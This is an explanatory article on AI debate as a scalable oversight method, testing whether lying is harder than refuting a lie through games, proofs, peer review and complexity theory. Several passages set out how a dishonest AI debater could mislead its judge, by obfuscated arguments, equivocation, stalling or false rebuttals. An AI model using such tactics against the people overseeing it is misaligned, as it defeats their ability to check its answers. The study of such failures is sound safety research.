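# Is lying harder than refuting a lie in AI debate?

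## The claim and the debate game it belongs to

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to answer honestly when the people training them cannot check the answers. Two systems argue over a question in front of a judge, usually a person, and the training rewards whichever one the judge declares the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They based it on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which other researchers have since reworded, tested and disputed.

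The proposal addresses a weakness in training from human feedback. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, but some answers look right and contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second system could point out the flaw. Its objection may be spurious, so there must be a chance to reply, then to answer that reply, and so on. Irving and colleagues turned this exchange into a debate game.

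### The rules, and a holiday

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and each debater plays only to raise its own chance of winning. The rules don't assign either debater to lie, but experimenters often do, to test whether an honest debater can beat a liar. Users of a trained system can take the opening answer without running the debate, because a debater that expects a challenge has reason to open with an answer it can defend.

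In this debate game, a debater wins by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. This differs from competitive debating, where speakers are penalized for leaving an opponent's point unanswered.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which the judge had forgotten, and now Bali looks hopeless. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice can think of nothing else that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. The debate doesn't end just because the judge feels certain, since the judge might have felt sure after Bob's opening and sure of the opposite one statement later. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii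 halfway through. She would lose, because Bali has already beaten Alaska, the answer she chose to defend.

The debaters never mentioned the beaches, the cost or the jet lag. All the possible exchanges form a tree, in which every statement branches into the replies that someone could make to it. The full reason why Bali beats Alaska is the whole tree, which is far too large to show to anyone. The debate shows one path through it, and that path is evidence about the rest because Alice chose it to win. She would have complained about the heat if that had been the stronger objection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up essay on the human side of debate, includes that other path. The debater for Alaska says that Bali is too hot, and the opponent replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. The debater for Alaska then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer,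 and the opponent replies that it is January. The inference from one path to the rest depends on Alice's skill. If she cannot tell a strong objection from a weak one, her defeat over passports is poor evidence that she would also have lost on the weather.

### The claim and the hopes attached to it

Irving and colleagues wrote that the usefulness of debate depends on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They offered some evidence for it, including a theorem about idealised debaters with unlimited computing power, but said that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

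"AI safety via debate" lists three further things we could hope for if lying is harder than refuting a lie. The first is that both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The second is that ordinary training methods can find such an equilibrium, or something near it, and stay there. The third is that debaters trained this way would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures, which matters because developers might otherwise prefer the unsafe systems.

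The claim does not guarantee any of the three. Irving and colleagues describe how training could cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest, they lose the ability to spot lies because there are none to spot, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. This could happen even if refuting a lie is always easy in principle. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving went through the reasoning from "lying is very hard" to "the winning move is to tell the truth" to a system that shares human values, and then remarked that "those are large assumptions."

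### What "harder" could mean

The paper never defines "harder". When reporting a small experiment with images, it calls lying harder under a rule that makes the liar lose more often. Later, it calls lying harder "given a human judge", which makes the difficulty depend on the judge. Readers have since interpreted the word in at least three ways.

Lying might demand more skill or computation, because a liar has to invent a state of affairs and keep it consistent, while an honest debater can look and report. OpenAI's announcement *AI safety via debate* (2018) mentions that "it's cognitively difficult to construct a detailed lie" when discussing an informal game in which two people argue over whether a picture hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog. To be fair to the liar, the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information. Otherwise, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*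 points out, a judge could ruin the game by giving each side fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had a similar worry about their human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The dishonest one often took longer to write, so they withheld each round's speeches from the judge until both were in.

All these researchers treated the liar's extra effort as a nuisance to remove. They were right to, because although people find lying harder, a language model may invent details as fluently as it reports them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, offers a version of the same idea that doesn't depend on how hard people find lying. It requires an honest strategy that a debater can carry out efficiently and that defeats any dishonest strategy, even one backed by unlimited computation.

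A different claim is that it is harder to lie *convincingly* than to refute a lie, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put it in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Without the word "convincingly" the claim would be false, since anyone can make up a falsehood in a second. The hard part has to be making a lie that survives questioning. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the opposite case, the "obfuscated argument", which is a dishonest argument that one debater can produce efficiently and the other cannot efficiently refute. It names such arguments as a major obstacle for earlier theory.

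Finally, "harder" might just mean that the honest side wins more often when the debaters are evenly matched. Michael and colleagues interpret the claim similarly, as saying that the most successful debating strategies lead judges to good decisions rather than tricking or confusing them. In *Writeup*, a report on debates that OpenAI ran between people in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues wanted honest strategies to have a "fundamental, systematic advantage". Their target was for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. They note that a lower figure is enough for optimal play to be honest, as long as the judge prefers honesty more than half the time against every dishonest strategy. An experiment with randomly chosen debaters doesn't establish this, because honesty could win on average even if practised debaters would learn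 to lie successfully.

Lying can be harder than refuting in one of these senses but not in another. The game rewards winning regardless of effort, so a debater can still gain from a lie that is hard to construct, and the honest side can still win with a laborious refutation, as long as each has the resources. Training responds to the honest side's win rate against the best liar available. Skill and effort matter because they help predict that rate, especially for a bounded debater, meaning one with limited computing power, as every real system is.

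The word "lie" is also ambiguous. Most experimenters assign one debater the wrong answer and count its arguments as lies. Carro and colleagues object that a debater lies only if it disbelieves what it argues, and that one sincerely convinced of a wrong answer might argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one. They put moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion to four language models, kept the 145 on which no model changed its view when the question was reworded, and had the models debate them with a weaker model as judge. All four were more persuasive when arguing for what they believed. However, another model that compared individual arguments out of context rated those that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant.

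Carro and colleagues count the persuasion result in favour of the claim, but the support is thin. The questions have no agreed right answers, so nobody can say whether the judge chose the true one. The judge also chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing, so some of the debaters' advantage may have come from defending views the judge already held. In what follows, the honest debater defends an answer it believes is correct, and the dishonest debater defends one it believes is wrong.

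### What a cheap refutation needs

In his podcast interview, Irving gives an example of a lie that would probably lose a debate. A debater claims that quantum computers can solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The opponent asks for the algorithm. Answering "Maybe there is one" will probably lose, so the liar has to make one up, and the opponent questions its details until the dispute comes down to simple algebra that the judge can verify. This works only if four conditions hold, and each of them can fail.

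1. A flaw exists that is small enough to point at. Suppose that the answer to a question is "yes" only if a thousand features are all present, and they are, but a liar says that one is missing: no single feature proves the liar wrong.
2. The opponent can find the flaw. A liar may offer two statements of which at least one must be false, when nobody alive can tell which.
3. The opponent can show the flaw to the judge. If both debaters saw a coin land heads and the judge will never see it, the liar can say "tails" in perfect safety.
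4. No false rebuttal undoes the refutation. Suppose that expedited passports really take two months: Alice's objection to Bali was sound, and Bob still wins if the judge accepts his two weeks.

The thousand-feature example is based on *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a mathematical study of simplified debates. The paper shows that debating a question of this form can take as many rounds as the question has features.

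A refutation can fail for more ordinary reasons than the judge never having seen the coin. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A person may also be able to check any three consecutive statements of a debate but lose track of the argument over a hundred. Irving said in the interview that the whole approach assumes judging is easier than debating, and that he considered that unresolved.

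False rebuttals also come in several kinds. Barnes and colleagues describe a liar who uses a phrase with two meanings. Under one meaning the statement is true but doesn't support the conclusion, and under the other it would support the conclusion but is false. When the opponent attacks one meaning, the liar claims to have meant the other. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes how a liar can also stall until the judge runs out of patience and falls back on a first impression. An observer can at least detect this sort of trouble. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements, and they regard debate as failing if each new statement still changes that opinion at the end.

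### False claims and flawed arguments

The game mostly rewards refuting the argument for a claim, which is different from refuting the claim itself. For example, Bali may be the right choice even if Bob defends it by wrongly saying that the flight takes an hour. Under the rules, Alice should win if she refutes the remark about the flight, though Bali is no worse a destination than before. The rule that one flaw is enough also lets a dishonest debater beat an honest one who argues carelessly. It helps the honest side only if true answers tend to have arguments without flaws and honest debaters can find those arguments. The rule is poorly suited to arguments that rely on many weak pieces of evidence. For these, Irving and colleagues would have debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when its defender has overstated it.

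The reverse case is worse for the claim. Everyone competent knows that the answer is false, but nobody can point to the step where the argument for it fails. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* gives the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Standard tests prove that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and so none except itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of the two statements is false but cannot say which. A debater who could always say which could factor the number by moving X up or down after each reply to close in on a factor.

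So the honest side can prove that the claim is false but can't point to the flaw in the argument for it. The dishonest side can then reply that the honest proof must also contain a mistake that is hard to find. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work in a real debate, because the honest debater could probably explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. But it shows a problem with the rules OpenAI was using in 2019, under which the judge accepted an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't point out a flaw in it.

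### Why the debaters have to be matched

The discussion so far assumes two debaters of roughly equal ability. Irving and colleagues say that if Alice is much the stronger debater, Bob may be unable to refute some of her lies. He can't point out a flaw that only Alice can see, and a clever enough rebuttal can obscure a flaw that he does see. Their remedy is self-play, in which one network takes both sides, so the liar has no knowledge that its opponent lacks. With ability held equal, any remaining advantage should come from the difference between lying and refuting, which is the comparison the claim is about.

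When debaters take turns, even equally able ones are in unequal positions because one of them speaks last. In the turn-based debates run by Carro and colleagues, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. Irving and colleagues had anticipated this kind of imbalance and proposed having both sides speak at once, or running each debate twice and reversing the order the second time.

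Even with fair turns, it is an assumption that training produces evenly matched debaters. This assumption can fail if training enters a cycle in which honest debaters forget how to catch liars. The standard set by Brown-Cohen and colleagues would remove the need to limit the liar's strength to match the honest debater's, because it requires the honest debater to win however much computing power the liar has.

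## Analogies with consistent stories, board games, courts and scientific review

Irving and colleagues argue largely by analogy that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar who has to answer questions about a picture struggles to keep the story consistent. A novice can see who won a game of Go, and someone who knows little mathematics might settle a dispute over a long proof by checking one line of it. Juries choose between experts who know far more than they do. Each analogy can be tested against the four conditions for an easy refutation: a flaw exists, the opponent can find it, the opponent can show it to the judge, and no false rebuttal undoes the refutation.

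### A lie has to fit the facts around it

In OpenAI's cat-or-dog game, two people argue in ordinary language about a photograph that the judge can't see. They can draw rectangles on the photograph, and the judge sees those rectangles on a blank background. Anything they say may be false, but each can reveal one pixel to the judge, and nobody can fake that pixel. Irving and colleagues advise assigning the sides at random, because two people who choose their own sides might both tell the truth.

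Suppose the picture shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, draws a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob is arguing for a dog, so he can't admit there is an eye there. He says the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around that spot. Now Bob has to explain those places too. He can say they are green, which revealing a pixel could disprove, or he can invent a reason why the grass stops there. Eventually the argument narrows to a pixel he can't plausibly explain, and Alice wins by revealing it.

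Each player can reveal only one pixel, but that is enough to back up every statement about colour in the game. If Alice lies about the colour of a spot, Bob can win at once by revealing it. If he keeps his pixel after she makes a claim, he in effect admits that she is right. The players may not need to reveal a pixel until the end.

All four conditions hold here. A photograph of a cat differs from one of a dog in many places, and a false description can go wrong in any of them. Both debaters can see those places and can use the pixel to show one to the judge, and no rebuttal can change the pixel's colour. Bob is under pressure because his claims have to agree with facts that the judge could check. Without the pixel, Alice and Bob could contradict each other about every spot, and the judge would be left with two stories, each consistent with itself.

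Even with the pixel, Bob loses only if his story commits him to a wrong colour somewhere. A more careful liar would accept every colour that Alice names and dispute only what the colours depict. This would be hopeless with a sharp portrait of a cat and might work with a blurred animal in the distance. (In a related experiment with images of handwritten digits, passing off a 4 as a 9 was one of the easier lies.)

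There is little evidence from actual play. Irving and colleagues played the game informally at OpenAI and found that the honest side tended to win, but they published no count of games and left a formal experiment for later. They also remark that someone could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

The argument from consistency is weaker when many different stories fit the facts. Suppose the judge wants to know the typical result of a simulation in which every step includes some random noise. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that each step is plausible but the final result is very improbable. The liar will then have a good answer whichever step the opponent questions. An honest debater could sometimes find an overall measurement that drifts in a way chance would not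 produce, but they don't believe such a measurement exists in general.

### Go, chess and the missing score

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, and the one with the higher score at the end wins. Suppose AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than people do, recommends a move. A novice cannot tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of the program can show its best reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game is over and the novice can count the score. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero itself as a version of debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge.

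The novice doesn't have to understand any of the moves, and probably couldn't say afterwards which were mistakes. The result is informative because both players were trying to win. But one game between two professionals shows only which is probably the better player, because the stronger player sometimes loses.

A debate about an open question has no obvious equivalent of the score in Go. The rules of Go exclude illegal moves, but debaters are allowed to make false statements. The rules of Go also fix how the game relates to the question. A position is a win for Black if Black can win from it, so playing on is the right way to find out. No such rule connects the processing time for a passport to whether Bali is the best place for a holiday, so the judge has to decide both how long the passport will take and whether that matters. The nearest thing to a score in a debate is therefore the judge's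 opinion of the last disputed point and of how it bears on the question.

Professional Go games rarely last more than 400 moves. A debate also has to stop at some limit, even if the question is still open. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could argue that the question can't be settled within, say, 100 statements, and prove this by holding out for 100 statements against an opponent who is trying to win quickly. Anyone can verify that a Go player has held out, but a judge may not be able to tell whether a debater who is still making statements has already lost the argument.

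Debate resembles Go more closely in its incentives than in its scoring. A Go player who is behind will often start a large fight, which lowers their expected score but raises their chance of winning. A losing debater has the same reason to gamble, for example by misleading the judge. The paper's suggested remedy is for the judge to award points on a scale, so that reckless moves lose points on average. This requires finer judgements, and the judge may already be struggling to name a winner.

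*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, by Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, proposed training some chess advisers to help a player and others to make the player lose, without telling the player which was which. *Deception Chess* describes an informal game of this kind with human advisers. A player faced the computer program Komodo 12 and took advice from three people, one honest and two deceptive. Somebody else had assigned their roles at random and told them in private. The player had to choose moves by judging the advisers' explanations, before the result of the game could show who was right.

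A single game can't establish how often honest advice wins. The set-up also differs from debate. Two liars against one honest adviser is harder on the honest side than an even match, but the player can see how earlier suggestions turned out and stop trusting whoever recommended the bad ones, which helps the honest side. A test closer to debate would ask for a single move in a difficult position where the best choice depends on long-term strategy, because a player can often check a short tactical sequence without help.

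Other experiments show that a game with a perfectly reliable score can still mislead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could easily beat them. In the most effective attack, KataGo builds a large ring of stones and doesn't respond as its opponent surrounds the ring until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned this attack and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

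A novice could have named the right winner in every one of those games by counting the score, but anyone who inferred that the winner was the better player, or had been right about the opening position, would often have been wrong. Those inferences failed because the opponent could not find the flaw. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, which is also how Irving and colleagues would keep two debaters evenly matched. Self-play gives both sides the same blind spots, so neither learns to exploit them. Two matched debaters could therefore miss the same error, leaving the judge with no sign of it.

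### One line in a thousand pages

Mathematical proofs look like a better case, because every step is written out and follows from earlier ones by rules both sides accept. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof first goes wrong at Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of the words mean, so the debaters continue until they disagree about a single inference.

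The paper's example comes from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Alice and Bob agree that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that she is wrong, because the conclusion follows from the form of the sentences. By the same reasoning, if there is only one king, and each king has only one crown, then there is only one king's crown.

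Alice is the dishonest debater here, and her lie is a false accusation. She can't move on to another line, because she committed at the start to Lemma 23.8 being the *first* mistake, which meant accepting everything before it. Without that commitment, she could keep rejecting one statement after another until the judge gave up.

The paper expects readers to feel uneasy about this example. It asks whether people are good at checking sentences full of words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but has a hidden flaw the opponent misses. The case for the method is stronger where people can handle an unfamiliar concept mechanically, by following rules for its use. But the paper notes that human reasoning routinely relies on complex concepts that nobody knows how to formalise.

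The example also assumes that whoever attacks a faulty proof knows where to look. Scientific journals have tested something close to this by planting errors in papers and sending them to reviewers. Godlee and colleagues, in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports affected how many weaknesses they noticed.

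*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer over the course of the study. Between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on academic publishing. On average, they found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers. Short training courses made little difference.

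A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to look for others, so these figures don't show that refutation fails two times out of three. Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, made this point in a letter to *Times Higher Education* after unknowingly reviewing a paper with eight planted errors for a similar *BMJ* test. Her review listed three fatal flaws, described the paper as probably never publishable and offered a fuller list, which the journal never requested. In the larger trial, 76% of the reviewers who had received no training recommended rejecting the second paper. Under the rules of AI debate, one demonstrated flaw would have been enough to reject it.

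However, the nine errors gave every reviewer nine chances to find one. Reviewers found 2.58 on average, so the typical planted error escaped about 71% of them. If a liar makes only one false step, and it is no easier to spot than these errors, most reviewers working at the same level of effort would miss it. Reviewers who let a paper through had generally missed problems rather than noticed and excused them. The most frequently noticed error in all three papers was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

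Peer reviewers, unlike debaters, have limited time and no prize for finding a flaw. AI systems may also search more patiently than people. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers and confirmed all five mistakes it flagged. The planted-error studies therefore give a poor estimate of how often a strong debater would find a flaw, but they do show that an expert looking for problems can miss one in plain view.

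A recent computer check of a mathematical proof is an even better demonstration. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff and dozens of AI agents rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work took 24 days and drew on 715 papers and books. Most of the errors it exposed were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing assumptions, but the team also had to resolve 34 more serious departures from the published record.

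The most substantial of these concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification relies on. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion that the theorem's 1986 proof depends on. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), identifies one as the group PSL<sub>2</sub>(49). This group has only 58,800 elements, whereas the Monster, the subject's largest exceptional example, has about 8 × 10<sup>53</sup>. The flaw had been in print for forty years. Almost all the difficulty was in finding the counterexample. Once somebody had found it, an expert could state it in a few symbols, and no rebuttal could have saved the assertion.

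The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it in a different way. A debater who defended it with the 1986 proof could therefore have lost despite being right, like Bob with his wrong flight time to Bali. Finding a sound proof took a new theorem in group theory.

A computer check in Lean is about as close as mathematics gets to the score in Go, but people still have to understand what it settles. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, around 45% of them with some Lean code. The post mentions three retractions because of a sign error, all among papers without such code. It also advises running some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. Among other things, a reader needs to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, since a computer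 can correctly verify a proof of something else. Judging whether two statements match is much easier than judging 15,000 pages, but it still takes someone who understands both.

### Courts and debating competitions

Irving and colleagues compare their debaters to expert witnesses in court, where jurors often have to choose between experts who understand the subject far better than they do. They consider legal argument a useful model because it already involves specialists explaining technical details to people with no background in the field, but they also describe differences that make it imperfect.

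A lawyer argues for a client, and a competitive debater argues for whichever side the organisers assign, so both need to be good at making a weak case look strong. AI debate never forces a debater to defend a falsehood, which removes one reason to practise deception. The main reason remains, because a debater that could win by lying would still have a reason to learn how.

A prosecutor with five pieces of evidence can lose one and still win the case, whereas one exposed flaw is supposed to decide an AI debate. A competitive debater can gain by making many quick arguments and hoping the opponent leaves some unanswered. This tactic is riskier in AI debate, because each additional weak argument gives the opponent another target.

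Human judges may not apply such a rule. Suppose that Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. Irving and colleagues worry that the judge may still believe the powerful one. They suggest explicitly instructing judges to, among other things, punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has exposed it, even if that leaves the original question unanswered. A juror who ignored a strong case because of one bad argument would seem unreasonable, so judges would have to abandon a sensible habit to follow these instructions.

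Courts also provide little evidence about whether honesty has an advantage, because there is usually no independent record of what happened to check the verdict against. By contrast, a researcher who plants nine errors in a paper knows how many there are, and anyone can count the stones at the end of a Go game. People can describe the methods courts use against liars, such as cross-examination, without knowing how often those methods work.

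### What the favourable cases have in common

The analogies support the claim best when the rules are fixed, the final check is easy and the information is complete. Fixed rules prevent a liar from changing the subject or disputing what a result means. An easy final check, such as looking at a pixel, a score or a single inference, lets the judge see the flaw and leaves the liar with no reply. With complete information, the honest debater has access to everything that could reveal the lie.

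Debaters can still miss a flaw they have access to, though. KataGo had the whole board as input, and any group theorist could read the 1986 proof. Most questions people would want to ask an AI system also lack the other two advantages. The debaters would have to substitute for them by narrowing a broad disagreement to something the judge can check, and how far they can do so depends partly on the form of the disputed claim.

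## The logical form of a claim and the cost of refuting it

An opponent can refute the claim that all swans are white by producing one black swan. The claim that there is a white raven is much safer for a debater, because no number of black ravens contradicts it. The philosopher of science Karl Popper made this asymmetry central to his account of science. He argued that a law of nature works as a prohibition. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine, and one working machine would refute it. A "there is" claim with no limits of place or time can't be refuted this way, since nobody can search the whole universe to show that something never exists in it.

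One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim in logic, but not in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted that a single conflicting observation never settles the matter for working scientists, because the observation may be biased or the measurement wrong. At some point people have to decide which reports to accept. Popper compared this decision to a jury's verdict, which may be mistaken and which a court can quash. In AI debate, the judge makes this decision, so a black swan refutes "all swans are white" only if the judge accepts that it is black and a swan.

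### Making the claimant name an instance

Most debates concern a limited number of cases, so an opponent could in principle refute a false "there is" claim by checking every case, but this may take far too much work. Suppose the debaters are arguing about a contract with 1,000 clauses, which is too long for the judge to read. The amount of work needed to refute a false claim about the contract depends on the claim's logical form.

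| Form and example | What refutes it, if it is false | Who has to supply it in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| All: "Every clause is lawful" | One unlawful clause | The opponent |
| None: "No clause mentions pets" | One clause that does | The opponent |
| There is: "Some clause lets the tenant leave early" | A check of all 1,000 clauses | The claimant has to name a clause, and the opponent shows that it says something else |
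| For every, there is: "Every fee has a clause that caps it" | One fee, and a check that no clause caps it | The opponent names the fee, then the claimant has to name the clause |
| Most: "Most clauses favour the landlord" | 500 clauses that don't | The claimant gives a count for each half of the contract, and the opponent picks a half with a false count |
| Exactly *n*: "Exactly twelve clauses mention money" | A thirteenth clause or, if there are too few, a check of all 1,000 | The claimant lists twelve, and the opponent names one that is missing or doesn't belong |

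A false "there is" claim becomes easy to refute once the rules require its author to name the instance, because the judge then reads one clause instead of a thousand. Popper described something similar in chemistry. Nobody could test the bare claim that an element with atomic number 72 exists, and attempts to find the element failed until Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties. The earlier lie that one of a thousand features is missing is also a "there is" claim, so one check is enough to refute it if the liar has to say which feature is missing.

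This rule can also hurt an honest debater. RSA-2048 has smaller factors, but nobody can name them, so a debater who says they exist would have to explain why standard primality tests are reliable.

"Most" is harder because no single clause decides it. The debaters have to keep dividing the contract until they disagree about one clause. This requires the judge to understand which clauses belong to each part, and the debaters to be able to count them. Irving and colleagues say the procedure works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not give the right outcome in general. For instance, adding up clauses can't settle whether the contract as a whole favours the landlord, since one clause about eviction could outweigh a hundred about gardening.

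### Quantifiers as turns

In the claim about fees, the opponent chooses a fee and the claimant answers with a clause. Logicians call "for all" and "there is" quantifiers, and have long interpreted them as moves in a game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, the philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested in 1898 that "every" and "some" differ in who chooses the object. Leon Henkin and Jaakko Hintikka developed the idea from the late 1950s. In Hintikka's game, one player chooses an object for each "there is" and the other chooses one for each "for all". The sentence is true exactly when the player who chooses for "there is" has a winning strategy, a way of playing that wins whatever the other player does.

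If such a game has to end after a set number of moves, and both players see every move, one of them always has a winning strategy. Ernst Zermelo knew this in 1913. Perfect players would therefore always reveal whether the sentence was true. Hidden moves can remove this guarantee. If one player secretly picks 0 or 1 and the other has to match it, neither has a strategy that is certain to win. Debaters who speak at the same time, so that neither has the advantage of speaking last, could face the same problem.

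### The ladder from P to PSPACE

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to answer a question grows with the question's length. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure, *H*, which can answer only questions in P when it works alone.

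NP contains the questions for which every true "yes" has a witness, a reasonably short piece of evidence that the judge can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a particular map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Finding such a colouring may be very hard, but the judge can check one by looking at each border. The class coNP contains the questions for which every true "no" has a witness. One example is whether every way of colouring the map with three colours produces a clash, since one colouring without a clash proves that the answer is no.

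NP questions therefore have the form "there is", and coNP questions have the form "for all". A false "yes" to a coNP question always has a short witness of falsity, a small piece of evidence that the judge can check and that is enough to refute the claim. A false "yes" to an NP question may have no such witness until the liar has to produce the colouring. The opponent can then point to one border with the same colour on both sides.

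With more statements, the debaters can combine the two forms. The claim that Alaska is the best holiday destination means no other destination beats it. Alice names Alaska, and Bob can reply with any rival. Irving and colleagues note that if the judge can compare any two destinations correctly, two statements are enough to find the best one, because Alice loses if she names any other. The judge in their story couldn't compare Alaska with Bali unaided, so that debate needed more statements.

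Each extra statement adds another quantifier. With ∃*x* for "there is an *x* such that", ∀*y* for "for all *y*" and *q* for the question, the paper's ladder looks like this:

| Statements | What optimal play decides | Class | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) | P | Supervised learning, in which a system learns from answers that people supply |
| 1 | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | Reinforcement learning, in which a system earns rewards for answers that the judge approves |
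| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ<sub>2</sub>P | Games with two statements |
| A fixed number *n* | ∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* … *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*, …) | Σ<sub>*n*</sub>P | Games with *n* statements |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | The same, with more quantifiers for longer questions | PSPACE | Debates of variable length |

PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This is a generous limit, because a computer can reuse memory but not time. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns, as well as all the other classes in the table.

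### Why enough turns reach PSPACE

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer after polynomially many statements. Their proof takes two sentences because it relies on a textbook result. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied idealised computers whose calculations branch. At some branching points the machine accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at others only if they all do. They proved that the problems such machines can decide in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE. Debate has the same structure, since on each of her turns Alice needs to find one good statement that survives every reply Bob could make.

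The proof by Chandra and colleagues uses repeated halving, similar to Savitch's earlier method. Suppose that a program can answer the question with *s* bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in its instructions. The memory has 2<sup>*s*</sup> possible states. A program that returned to an earlier state would loop forever, so this one must finish within 2<sup>*s*</sup> steps. Alice claims that it finishes with "yes". She must state what its memory contains halfway through, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and after *s* rounds only one step is left. The judge checks whether the program takes that step.

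If Alice's claim is true, she can give the real midpoint every time. Both halves are then true, so the last step will be correct whichever halves Bob chooses. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she gives, because two true halves would make the whole true. Bob chooses a false half each time, and they arrive at a step that the program doesn't take. A program with 300 bits of memory could pass through more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the debate would still need only 300 rounds.

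Debate can't go beyond PSPACE either. A computer can work out who wins under optimal play by trying every possible exchange. This may take exponential time, but the computer needs to store only the exchange it is currently trying.

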